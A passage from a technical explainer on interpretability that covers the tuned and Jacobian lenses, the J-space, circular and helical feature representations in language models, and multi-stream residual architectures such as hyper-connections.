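Training adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ until the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The tuned lens predicts the output better than the logit lens does. This may be because features change direction between layers and $A_l$ turns them back, but there are two other possible explanations.

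One is the offset, which is the same for every text. Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the learned matrix was effectively the identity, and the two lenses gave almost the same readouts once the offset was removed. The improvement from the offset in these layers therefore isn't evidence that any direction has changed.

The other is that the matrix can learn what later layers usually compute. On the Mars prompt, the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards. Mapping "Mars" to "red" helps the matrix predict the answer, even if the model has not yet computed the colour.

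Predicting the output is therefore no longer the main test of a lens. Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts that require the model to compute a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They checked whether each lens ranked the concept among its top tokens at any layer, and whether deleting or swapping the lens's direction for the concept changed the output. The tuned lens was the best at predicting the next token at every depth but the worst at finding the intermediate concepts.

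### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues' own method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change at one layer affects the final stream. Differentiating the sum above gives, at a single token position,

$$\frac{\partial x_L}{\partial x_l} = I + \sum_{k\ge l} \frac{\partial f_k(x_k)}{\partial x_l}.$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the change that addition carries forward, and the other terms represent how later layers respond to it. The logit lens keeps only $I$. The J-lens averages the whole matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens. It also includes effects on later token positions, which attention transmits:

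$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{L,t'}}{\partial x_{l,t}}\right] \quad (t' \ge t), \qquad \text{readout: } \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l x_l)\big)$$

Each row of $W_U J_l$ is the J-lens vector for one token at layer $l$. It points in the direction that, averaged over many texts, makes the model more likely to output that token now or later.

Like the tuned lens, the J-lens applies one matrix per layer, but this matrix comes from the model's own derivatives instead of being fitted to predict the output (*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, 2026). Neel Nanda argues in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that derivatives largely leave out associations because a tiny change doesn't switch on later nonlinear steps. Suppose a feature $a$ is 1 in one text out of 100 and 0 in the rest, and a later neuron computes $\max(0, a - 0.5)$ and writes towards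 an associated word. A fitted line has a slope of 0.5. The derivative is 1 in the single text and 0 in the others, so its average is only 0.01. The same averaging could hide a real connection that the model uses in only a few texts.

J-lens vectors measure fairly directly how directions change with depth. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, a token's J-lens vector is nearly orthogonal to its unembedding vector. Their average cosine then rises from near zero to about 0.7 over roughly 20 percent of the depth, and approaches 1 in the last few layers. The direction that leads the model to say a token therefore changes across the network. But the early values are weak evidence about any concept, because the J-lens vectors there occupy only a few dimensions and their readouts are mostly noise. The later rise from 0 to 0.7 is a turn of about 45 degrees. If the turn is steady, it is just over 2 degrees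 per percent of depth, so directions in neighbouring layers could still be nearly parallel.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared how the J-lens vectors are arranged relative to one another at different layers. The layers fell into three blocks, an early one, a long middle one and a short late one, and the arrangement was similar across the layers within each block. This is weaker evidence that directions persist, because rotating all the vectors together would leave their arrangement unchanged.

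The J-lens finds more concepts than the logit lens mainly because it includes tokens that the model might say later, not because features change direction between layers. Nanda notes that versions of the J-lens that consider only one token position do only slightly better than the logit lens in the quantitative tests. Gurnee and colleagues report, however, that even these single-position versions look better in earlier layers.

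### The J-space

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of all sums of at most $k$ J-lens vectors, each multiplied by a positive number. They don't define it as the subspace spanned by the J-lens vectors, because the vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, and the vectors together can span the whole stream. They usually set $k$ to 25 or less, because about 25 J-lens vectors are active above chance at a typical position. The J-space component of a stream vector is the point in the J-space nearest to it. This component accounts for at most 10 percent of the stream's variance.

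Readouts become meaningful at around layer 38. From there to about layer 92, they often correspond to concepts that are in neither the prompt nor the next token, and the same concept tends to stay at the top across several neighbouring tokens. In the last few layers, the readouts switch to the next token. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the top readout in the larger model Claude Opus 4.5 was 21 at about layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. The top readout at a single token position can therefore change completely between layers, although a drop in rank doesn't show that the earlier number has left the stream.

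A measurement that doesn't use the J-lens also shows where this range starts. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". At each layer, they measured where the stream lay on the line between its values for the two unmixed names. In early layers, the stream's position shifted roughly in proportion to the mixture. From about layer 38, it lay close to one country's value and switched abruptly to the other's at a certain mixture. The mixed embedding is still a term in the sum, so later layers must have added vectors that outweigh it. This is good evidence that the model re-encodes its input instead of just carrying it forward.

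To find out whether the model uses the J-space, they exchanged pairs of concepts. If $V$ contains the J-lens vectors of two tokens as columns, and $c = V^\dagger x$ gives the coordinates of the stream along them ($V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$), the edited stream is

$$x + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big),$$

where $\sigma$ swaps the two coordinates. For coordinates of 3 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant", the swap gives 0.5 and 3 and leaves everything orthogonal to the two vectors unchanged. After "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this swap changed the answer from 8 to 6.

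On 50 such two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. These swaps took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17 percent. This suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer, and that the swaps didn't work merely because the vector for "ant" contains some of the direction for "6".

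In a stricter test, Gurnee and colleagues started from directions found without the J-lens. For the two-step questions, they took differences of mean activations and split each into its J-space component and the rest. They split concept vectors the same way for a task in which the model is asked to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it.

| What they swapped | Two-step answer changed as expected | New item among the model's top five |
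|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% | 88% |
| J-space component only | 61% | 59% |
| The rest | 28% | 5% |
| The rest, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% | 0% |

The J-space component accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the variance of the directions for the two-step questions and 6 to 7 percent in the naming task. The J-lens selects directions by their effect on the output, so it is unsurprising that this component affects what the model names. The two-step result is more informative because the model has to process the swapped concept further to get the answer.

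Many later computations can use the same swapped vector. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. Across 16 kinds of question, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the experimenters doubled the strength of the swap. They worked almost perfectly for countries, but for numbers they never worked at normal strength.

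Some attention heads copy J-lens vectors without turning them much. To find these heads, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each J-lens vector by a head's $W_{OV}$ and checked whether the result was closer to the original than to the other J-lens vectors. They then removed the 1 percent of heads in the middle range that scored best on this measure and on amplification. In the most affected layers, 67 percent of the top 25 readout tokens stayed in the top 25, compared with 86 percent after removing random heads. These heads preserve a direction's meaning when they move information between positions, which matters as much to later layers as what addition carries forward.

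The evidence from the MLP layers is less clear. In the middle range, a J-lens vector fed into the next MLP layer produced an output about ten times as long as a random vector did. MLP layers therefore respond strongly to J-lens directions, but this doesn't show that they amplify them in the sense of the table above, because the output can point in a different direction.

### Disputes about the J-space

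Nanda, who wrote his review at Anthropic's request, is convinced that the model has a working memory for intermediate results. He reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. He had expected a concept that many circuits use to have a consistent direction at each layer, for efficiency reasons like those described earlier.

He is less convinced by some details, such as the claims about the J-space's structure, and suspects that some may not hold in other models. On some prompts in Qwen, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept. He also considers the J-lens a crude approximation that will miss concepts and show false ones. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that it can name only single-token concepts, so "photosynthesis" appears at best as "phot".

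As Yao, Li and Liu pointed out, a vector for reading the stream is a different kind of object from a vector to add to it. This is also a problem for the J-lens vectors, because Gurnee and colleagues use the rows of $W_U J_l$ for both. Their appendix shows that, if activations were Gaussian, an averaged derivative of this kind would equal an inverse covariance matrix times a difference of means, the same form as the best linear classifier. In the earlier two-dimensional example, adding the classifier's direction also changed an unrelated coordinate. A similar side effect could be one reason some swaps fail.

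*J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post by a self-described beginner who fitted the lens on up to 150 texts, is a more direct challenge. The J-lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. The original study also found the J-lens to be the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, so these results don't contradict it. In the post's other test, at layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, the J-lens also did worse at predicting the five tokens after the next one, which is more surprising because the lens averages over effects on later tokens. The post did not test whether the lens finds intermediate concepts.

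The post's results suggest that directions turn less in GPT-2 Small. The logit lens gave the model's next token a median rank between 1 and 43 at every layer. This is partly due to a constant in the final step that favours common tokens. Without it, the median rank at the first layer worsened from 43 to 910, though the logit lens still did better than the J-lens.

The J-space paper takes its name from the global workspace, a neuroscientific theory of consciousness, and the comparison prompted a separate debate. Dehaene and Naccache (2026, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*) discussed the comparison with Anthropic during the study, and some of their questions led to changes. The evidence about directions doesn't depend on the outcome of that debate.

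### Following features that have no token

Dictionaries of learned directions can follow features that don't correspond to a token. One approach, which Lawson and others took in 2024, trains a single SAE on stream vectors from every layer, so that all layers share one set of columns. In the same year, Lindsey and others introduced crosscoders, which give each feature one activation but a separate vector for each layer:

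$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W_e^{\,l}\, x_l + c\Big), \qquad \hat x_l = W_d^{\,l} f + b_l$$

The cosine between a feature's columns in $W_d^{\,l}$ and $W_d^{\,l+1}$ then measures how much its direction changes between the two layers. Balagansky et al. and Laptev et al. take a third approach, training a separate SAE for each layer and then matching features across layers.

These methods can classify the same change differently. For example, one feature might keep its direction, another might turn by 60 degrees but stay active on the same texts, and a third direction might stay the same but represent something different.

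| Feature | Match by direction (cosine above 0.7) | Match by the texts that activate it | Ideal crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its direction | Persists | Persists | One feature |
| Turns by 60 degrees | Vanishes, and a new one appears | Persists | One feature with two directions |
| Direction changes its meaning | Persists | Vanishes, and a new one appears | Two features with the same direction |

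Both ways of matching would count two out of three features as persisting, but not the same two. The share of features that persist is therefore meaningful only with the matching rule used to calculate it. It also needs a baseline from a single layer. Barez and colleagues reported that two SAEs trained on the same activations often share fewer than half of their features, so a feature without a match at the next layer has not necessarily vanished.

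*Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* instead links features by their causal effects. It places an SAE at every layer, removes one feature at a time, and records which features change in the next layer's SAE. Keeping only the strongest effects leaves chains of features that run through several layers. The text "Copyright (C" produces four chains, one about parentheses, one about acronyms and two about words beginning with C.

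Each chain was tested by removing it in a different text and comparing the effect with that of removing an arbitrary feature at each of the same layers.

| Chain removed | Predicted token | Original probability | Drop | Drop with arbitrary features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parentheses | ")" | 42.2% | 42.2 points | 3.0 points |
| Acronyms | "DI" | 99.9% | 80.7 points | 1.5 points |
| C-words, first chain | "NET" | 14.9% | 14.9 points | 14.8 points |
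| C-words, second chain | "NET" | 14.9% | 14.9 points | 14.9 points |

The parentheses and acronym chains clearly matter for these predictions, but the C-word results are no evidence that the C-word chains do, because arbitrary features had the same effect on the top token. Keeping only the features in a chain and removing all the others badly degraded the model's output.

Such chains also arise partly because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. If we remove a feature's vector at layer 3, it is also missing from the sum at layer 4, so the next SAE will record a change even if the layer in between does nothing. A chain shows that features with related meanings depend on one another, but not whether a layer actively maintained them or how far their directions turned. Because the chains include only the strongest effects, they also don't show what share of all features persists.

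### One direction before and after further training

Further training can also change a direction within the same layer. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared 200 mathematics problems with 200 trivia questions in Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers and a 1,024-dimensional stream. At each layer, Nabi computed the difference of means and measured how well it separated the two groups on held-out questions, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen problem scores higher than a randomly chosen trivia question. AUROC was about 0.99 at the first layer and reached 1.00 by about layer 18.

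The two groups are therefore easy to separate along one direction at each layer, but the direction may differ between layers. Nabi fitted a new one at each layer and did not compare them. The directions may also track vocabulary more than reasoning, since a classifier that saw only word frequencies was right 96 percent of the time.

Nabi then repeated the analysis on a published version of the model that others had trained further on mathematics with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The best AUROC was still 1.00, but the cosine between the two models' directions at the same layer averaged only 0.45, with a low of 0.17 around layer 15. A logistic regression probe gave nearly the same figures. The stream vectors also changed. For the same question, the two models' vectors had an average cosine of 0.99 at the first layer and 0.49 at the last.

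A low cosine between the old and new probes is weaker evidence of change than it seems, because many directions can separate the groups. Even in the original model, the probe and the difference of means had a cosine of only about 0.73 near layer 15, although both separated the groups almost perfectly. The differences of means are better evidence because the data determine them exactly, but they reflect every difference between the two groups, including vocabulary.

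Nabi tested each direction only on the model it came from, so the old direction might still work on the new model. At a cosine of 0.45, projecting onto the old direction would preserve 45 percent of the gap between the new class means, which could be enough to separate the classes if scores within each class vary little. Developers who monitor a model along a fixed direction would need to retest that direction after each round of training, because a newly fitted probe can score perfectly even when the old direction no longer works.

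## Which features are not single directions?

A direction can show how strongly a property is present, but the days of the week form a cycle with no strongest day. A model could represent them with two orthogonal directions, by placing day $k$ (counting from Monday as day 0) at

$$p_k = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right).$$

The seven points are evenly spaced around a circle, and going forward $n$ days is a rotation by $n$ sevenths of a turn:

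$$p_{k+n} = \begin{bmatrix} \cos\frac{2\pi n}{7} & -\sin\frac{2\pi n}{7} \\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{7} & \cos\frac{2\pi n}{7}\end{bmatrix} p_k$$

| Day | Reading along (1, 0) | Reading along (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

No single direction can represent this cycle. If moving forward one day always added the same amount $c$ to the reading, moving forward a week would add $7c$. But a week after Monday is Monday again, so $c$ would have to be zero. Along the direction (1, 0), Tuesday and Sunday have the same reading. Tilting the direction slightly gives all seven days different readings, but the readings don't follow calendar order.

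The two readings together identify every day. All seven points lie in the plane that the two directions span, which is a linear subspace, so a component can find the day with two dot products. It can detect one particular day with a single dot product, so "it is Tuesday" has a direction even though "the day of the week" does not. The dot product with Tuesday's own point is 1 for Tuesday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a neuron with a threshold of 0.8 would respond only to Tuesday.

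### Finding circles without looking for days

A two-dimensional feature might just be a combination of two simpler features. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al.) calls a feature reducible if we can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they split into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Its examples are latitude and longitude, which are independent, and dog breeds, which never occur together. Otherwise, the feature is irreducible. A circle is irreducible because its coordinates constrain each other however we rotate it. On a unit circle centered at the origin, for example, if one coordinate is 1, the other must be 0.

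Real data rarely fit such a definition exactly, so the researchers scored how close each two-dimensional cloud of points came to splitting. One score is the least information that one coordinate gives about the other across all rotations. The other is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line.

To find features that might not be single directions, Engels and colleagues grouped the columns of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by cosine similarity. An SAE could rebuild a circle from a few perpendicular columns, but the sparsity penalty discourages this. For a point halfway between two perpendicular columns, the two values add up to 1.41, whereas a column pointing at it needs a value of 1. The SAE should therefore learn many columns around the circle, and neighbouring columns will have high cosine similarity. They then rebuilt the stream from one group at a time and plotted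 the result.

In GPT-2, the search found circles for days of the week, months and the years of the 20th century. Among 1,000 groups, these three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the two scores combined. In Mistral 7B, the search found circles for days and months. It turned up few other interpretable features, and Engels and colleagues don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

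### Moving a day around the circle

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is".

| Model | Weekday questions right | Month questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Guessing would get about 7 and 12 right. GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than guessing, so a circle in the residual stream does not show that the model can calculate with it.

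For the other two models, they fitted a linear map from the residual stream at the day's token to the circle. They then moved the point on the circle from, for example, Monday's position to Thursday's, and replaced everything else in the vector with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the logits towards the answer for Thursday almost as much as copying the whole vector from a Thursday prompt did, so the position on the circle is nearly sufficient for these questions.

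The plane they found with the SAE also worked, and it carried over better to other layers. They measured the effect as the original answer's logit minus the new answer's, so a more negative number means a stronger effect. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the SAE plane gave −2.01 and the fitted plane gave −2.58. When they used the same two planes at layer 6, the SAE plane gave −2.32, while the fitted plane had almost no effect (0.03).

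They also moved the point to places where no day lies, both inside and outside the circle. The model's answer depended on the angle, which they take as evidence that the angle encodes the day. But the plane would divide into the same wedges if the model computed seven dot products, one for each day, and the largest determined its answer. Phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" are better evidence for a continuous circle. At layer 30, the points for such phrases lay between those for neighbouring days, shifted in the expected direction.

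### Numbers on a helix

Numbers have a size as well as repeating properties such as their last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and looked for repeating patterns in the stream after the first layer. They found strong ones with periods of 2, 5 and 10. For numbers below 100, the direction of greatest variance also tracked size roughly linearly. They combined these findings into a formula for the stream at a number $a$:

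$$h_a = C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^\top$$

Here $C$ is a fitted matrix and the periods $T$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100. The period 100 was chosen partly because our number system is decimal. With a single period, the formula describes an ordinary helix, a circle stretched out along a line.

On a circle, adding numbers means adding their angles. With a period of 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so the number 36 lies at 216 degrees and 59 at 324. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is equivalent to 180, the position of all numbers ending in 5, including the sum, 95.

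For each task, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave the model a problem with the wrong number and replaced the stream vector at that number with a fitted vector for the right one. The table shows how much this raised the logit of the right answer at the most effective layer.

| Task | Real vector | Helix | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
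| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

The nine-term helix did better on addition and subtraction than the same number of principal components. It did worse on the other three tasks in the table, so the residual stream probably contains information about numbers that the helix misses. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect, which rules out the possibility that the formula is flexible enough to fit anything.

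In GPT-J, heads in layers 9 to 14 mostly copy the two numbers' helices to the last token, and the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum. Copying alone isn't enough, because

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$

so adding two angles that both vary requires multiplication, which is nonlinear. Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B also had the helix for the sum at the last token, but Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the individual components only in GPT-J.

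### Counting characters along a curve

Predicting line breaks in text with a fixed line width is a harder counting problem. The model has to compare the number of characters in the current line with the width of earlier lines. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the stream for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages formed a twisting curve, which needed six dimensions to capture 95 percent of their variance. They call such a curve a feature manifold. Replacing the average for one count with that for another, within these six dimensions, changed where the model broke the line of text. A linear probe also predicts the count well after layer 1, explaining 98.5 percent of its variance, so a probe's success does not show that the model stores a feature along a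 single direction.

A curve lets an attention head compare two counts with a single rotation. As a simplified example, put a count of $i$ characters at the angle $i\theta$ on a circle and a line width of $k$ at $k\theta$. If the head's query and key matrices rotate one relative to the other by $5\theta$, its attention score is

$$\cos\big((k-i-5)\,\theta\big),$$

which is highest when five characters remain, whatever the width. If the model stored both as plain numbers, the score would depend on the product $i \times k$. A line with 45 of 50 characters filled would then get 2,250, and a half-empty line with 50 of 100 would get 5,000, so the score wouldn't show which line was about to end.

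Some heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku rotate the curve for the current character count until it lines up, at a small offset, with the curve for the line width. One head isn't enough to determine how many characters are left, because its output is similar for 5 and 17. Several heads with different offsets cover different parts of the range, and their outputs add up to a two-dimensional curve that separates all the values.

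A plain circle would also separate nearby counts poorly. If 150 counts share half a circle, each step is 1.2 degrees, and two counts that are ten apart still have a cosine of 0.98. Bending the curve through more dimensions separates nearby counts better, but it also produces what Gurnee and colleagues call ringing, where moderately distant counts have negative cosines and counts further apart have positive ones again. Ringing causes the kind of interference we saw in superposition.

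The curve forms in the residual stream as the outputs of the important first-layer attention heads add together. Each head's output lies almost along a straight line, but the lines differ between heads, and their sum is curved.

Researchers have since looked for the same curve in other models. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (2026) describes a small transformer trained on line breaks. Early in training, ablating the subspace for the count had no effect. The model began to predict line breaks accurately at about the time the curve formed, and the ablation then began to have an effect. This makes it less likely that the curve is a by-product of the text, though the model had only one task to learn.

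*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports SAE features in open models that each respond to a limited range of positions, as features in Claude do. Automatic labels often missed the role of these features in counting. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) repeats part of the original study on models including Llama 3.1 8B and disagrees with it on at least one point, so the details may differ between models.

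### Distance along the curve

If a feature lies on a curve, the straight-line distance between two of its values can be misleading. On a circle of days with radius 1, the straight-line distance is 0.87 between neighbouring days and 1.95 between days three steps apart, which is less than three times as far. The distances along the circle are 0.90 and 2.69, which have the correct ratio of one to three.

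Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, prove a general version of this. They describe a feature as a set of possible values with a distance $d$ between them, such as the number of days between two dates. They assume that each value has its own unit vector, which changes continuously with the value, and that for nearby values the cosine similarity is a smooth, decreasing function $g$ of $d^2$. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine, so for a small step

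$$\lVert v - v'\rVert^2 = 2 - 2g(d^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2.$$

Each small step along the curve therefore has length $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\,d$. These lengths add up, so the length along the curve between two values is proportional to the distance between them, even though the assumption concerns only nearby values.

They tested this on years in GPT-2 Small, and on colours and dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. The years were in almost perfect order along their curve, but the distances between them did not match the number of years, because recent years were further apart. When they instead used the distance between values of log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released, the correlation rose to 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the step from 1900 to 1910. This scale is plausible, but they chose it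 after seeing the mismatch, so it needs testing on other models and periods. Dates fitted their expected circle well, with a correlation of 0.97, but colours fitted theirs only weakly.

The curve also matters for steering. If we start at Monday and add the vector from Monday to Tuesday twice, we reach (0.25, 1.56), well outside the circle, rather than Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97). Modell and colleagues suggest learning the map from values to points on the curve and using it to steer.

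### A code that uses size instead of direction

Circles and curves still lie within their own subspaces. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a code that isn't confined to its own subspace. The experiments used gated recurrent units (GRUs) instead of transformers. GRUs are recurrent networks that keep a single vector as memory. The networks had to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens drawn from 30 symbols.

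The smallest networks marked a token's position by the size of its vector. In a simplified version, let A be (1, 0) and B be (0, 1), and scale the three positions by 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A, B, A becomes

$$1\,(1,0) + 0.1\,(0,1) + 0.01\,(1,0) = (1.01,\ 0.1).$$

The largest entry shows that A came first. Subtracting (1, 0) leaves (0.01, 0.1), so B is second, and subtracting (0, 0.1) leaves the last A. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one token to reach the next. No direction isolates the second token, because every direction that responds to it responds ten times as strongly to the same token in the first position.

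To test this, they tried to change a chosen token in the memory and checked whether the network then repeated the altered sequence.

| Method of editing | 64 entries | 256 entries | 1,024 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap a subspace for each position | 0% | 18% | 100% |
| Swap a subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens | 1% | 97% | 100% |
| Add the difference between two tokens at the position's scale | 87% | 91% | 94% |

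The evidence for the onion code comes from the smallest networks, where the last method works and the other two fail. Those networks had to store 270 combinations of token and position in 48 or 64 dimensions, and the onion code needs only 30 directions. The last method also works at every larger size, so its success alone does not show that a network uses the onion code.

Csordás and colleagues think transformers could learn such codes too, because the residual stream also holds many more features than it has dimensions, but they did not test any transformers. A transformer has less need for this particular code, since it keeps a separate stream for each token and attention can read from any of them directly.

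### Do these cases refute the hypothesis?

The answer depends mostly on which version of the hypothesis we test.

| Version | Status of circles and curves | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature has one direction | Counterexamples | An irreducible feature that the model uses as a unit |
| Features add up and scale with intensity, but may fill a subspace | Allowed | A feature whose vectors don't add to the rest, or whose length means something other than intensity |
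| One named feature is linear at one place in one model, on given texts | Depends on how we define the feature | No linear map recovers the feature accurately enough |

Lee and colleagues list the circles, the helix and the onion code as counterexamples to the strong form, and Kantamneni and Tegmark also regard their helix as evidence against it. However, circles fit Olah's definition (the second version in the table), which comes from an update that Anthropic asked readers to treat as informal. Yao and colleagues also consider circles compatible with linearity, because an invertible linear map takes planes to planes just as it takes lines to lines.

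The two sides disagree less than their wording suggests. Engels and colleagues originally called their paper *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. After a discussion with other researchers, they narrowed the title and explained that the circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace. Both sides now accept that the circles exist and that one direction can't represent a whole circle. The onion code is the more serious challenge because it also breaks the scaling rule. The length of a token's vector gives the token's position, not how strongly the token is present.

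One can still defend the claim that features are single directions by dividing a curve into pieces and giving each piece its own direction. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, ten SAE features cover the curve for character counts. Each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55, and two or three are active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. The features reproduce the curve closely, apart from slight kinks, so the activations give little reason to prefer either description. The curve explains the attention heads more simply, because one rotation works for every line width, whereas the ten features need a separate connection for each pair of ranges. Modell and colleagues suspect that much of the feature splitting in SAEs comes from dividing curves in this way.

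### Can redefining the feature always save the claim?

If we number the days of the week from 0 to 6, the best linear function of the points on the circle explains only 66 percent of the variance in that number. A linear map recovers the day perfectly if we instead define it as a point on a circle, or as seven yes-or-no features with thresholds.

The same kind of redefinition works even on the onion code. In the simplified version, we can give feature "A" the value 1.01 and "B" the value 0.1, which makes the memory exactly a sum of scaled directions. But the order of the tokens is then encoded in the digits of those values, and no linear read can extract it. If we allow any redefinition after seeing the data, no result could disprove the claim that features are directions.

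Lee and colleagues propose naming the feature before the test. This makes each claim falsifiable, but it would also have counted against a correct redefinition in the Othello model, where the labels changed from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours". That change also led to the testable prediction that adding a vector would edit the board, which proved correct. Redefining the onion features leads to no such prediction about reading or changing the token at a given position.

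A convincing counterexample in a transformer would therefore have to show, for the same feature, that swapping subspaces fails under every plausible definition and that a nonlinear edit succeeds, as it does in the smallest GRUs. Such a feature could still be understandable. A commenter on *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* points out that every feature could have a clear meaning even if the model stored it in a more complicated format than a direction.

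## What changes when a model has several residual streams?

Everything so far has assumed one residual stream per token position. DeepSeek-V4, a family of language models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026, has four per position. These models' features may still be directions, but a component no longer has to read everything that earlier components wrote, and researchers have to specify which stream a direction belongs to.

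Designers added streams so that a model could carry more information between layers without making its components larger. Widening a single stream also makes room for more information, but it normally requires larger input and output matrices in every component, and so more computation. In 2024 Zhu and others introduced hyper-connections, which keep several streams and combine them into one vector of ordinary length before each component.

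### How hyper-connections work

Stack the $n$ streams at one token position as the rows of a matrix $X_l$. The update is

$$X_{l+1} = M_l X_l + w_l\, f_l(r_l X_l).$$

The streams start as identical copies of the embedding. The $n$ read weights in $r_l$ combine the streams into the component's input, and the $n$ write weights in $w_l$ set how much of the output goes to each stream. The $n$-by-$n$ mixing matrix $M_l$ exchanges content between the streams as they pass to the next layer. With one stream and $r_l$, $w_l$ and $M_l$ all set to 1, the update is the ordinary $x + f(x)$, as *go-mHC* (2026) notes.

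Suppose two streams hold (4, 0) and (0, 4), and a component has read weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Its input is (3, 1). If it outputs (0, 2) and has write weights of 1 and 0.5, the streams become (4, 2) and (0, 5).

| Step | Stream one | Stream two |
|---|---|---|
| Before | (4, 0) | (0, 4) |
| Each stream keeps 0.9 of itself and takes 0.1 of the other | (3.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 3.6) |
| The component's output is added | (3.6, 2.4) | (0.4, 4.6) |

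The model recomputes these weights for every token at every layer. Each weight is the sum of a learned constant and a term that depends on the current streams. With four streams, each update uses only 24 weights, so the extra arithmetic is small.

### Why free mixing is unstable

Substituting the update into itself gives

$$X_L = (M_{L-1}\cdots M_0)\,X_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (M_{L-1}\cdots M_{l+1})\, w_l\, f_l(r_l X_l).$$

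A single-stream model adds the embedding directly into the final sum, but a model with several streams first multiplies it by a mixing matrix at every update. If every row of each matrix summed to 1.1, sixty updates would amplify a signal shared by all the streams about 300 times. With row sums of 0.9, they would shrink it to about 0.2 percent of its original size. Experiments by He and colleagues had already shown in 2016 that rescaling the shortcut in a deep network can ruin training.

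Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, observed this problem in a model with 27 billion parameters and four streams. The model's loss jumped after about 12,000 training steps, and the product of its mixing matrices amplified signals up to 3,000 times. Their remedy, which DeepSeek published in December 2025, is manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC). It requires every mixing matrix to have no negative entries, and each row and column to sum to one.

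Because the rows sum to one, each new stream is a weighted average of the old ones, so mixing can't make the values grow out of control. The columns also sum to one, so mixing redistributes the streams' contents without changing their total. A product of such matrices has the same properties, so this holds for any number of layers.

For example, suppose a component writes a signal of size 1 to stream one, and every later update uses the matrix

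$$M = \begin{bmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{bmatrix}.$$

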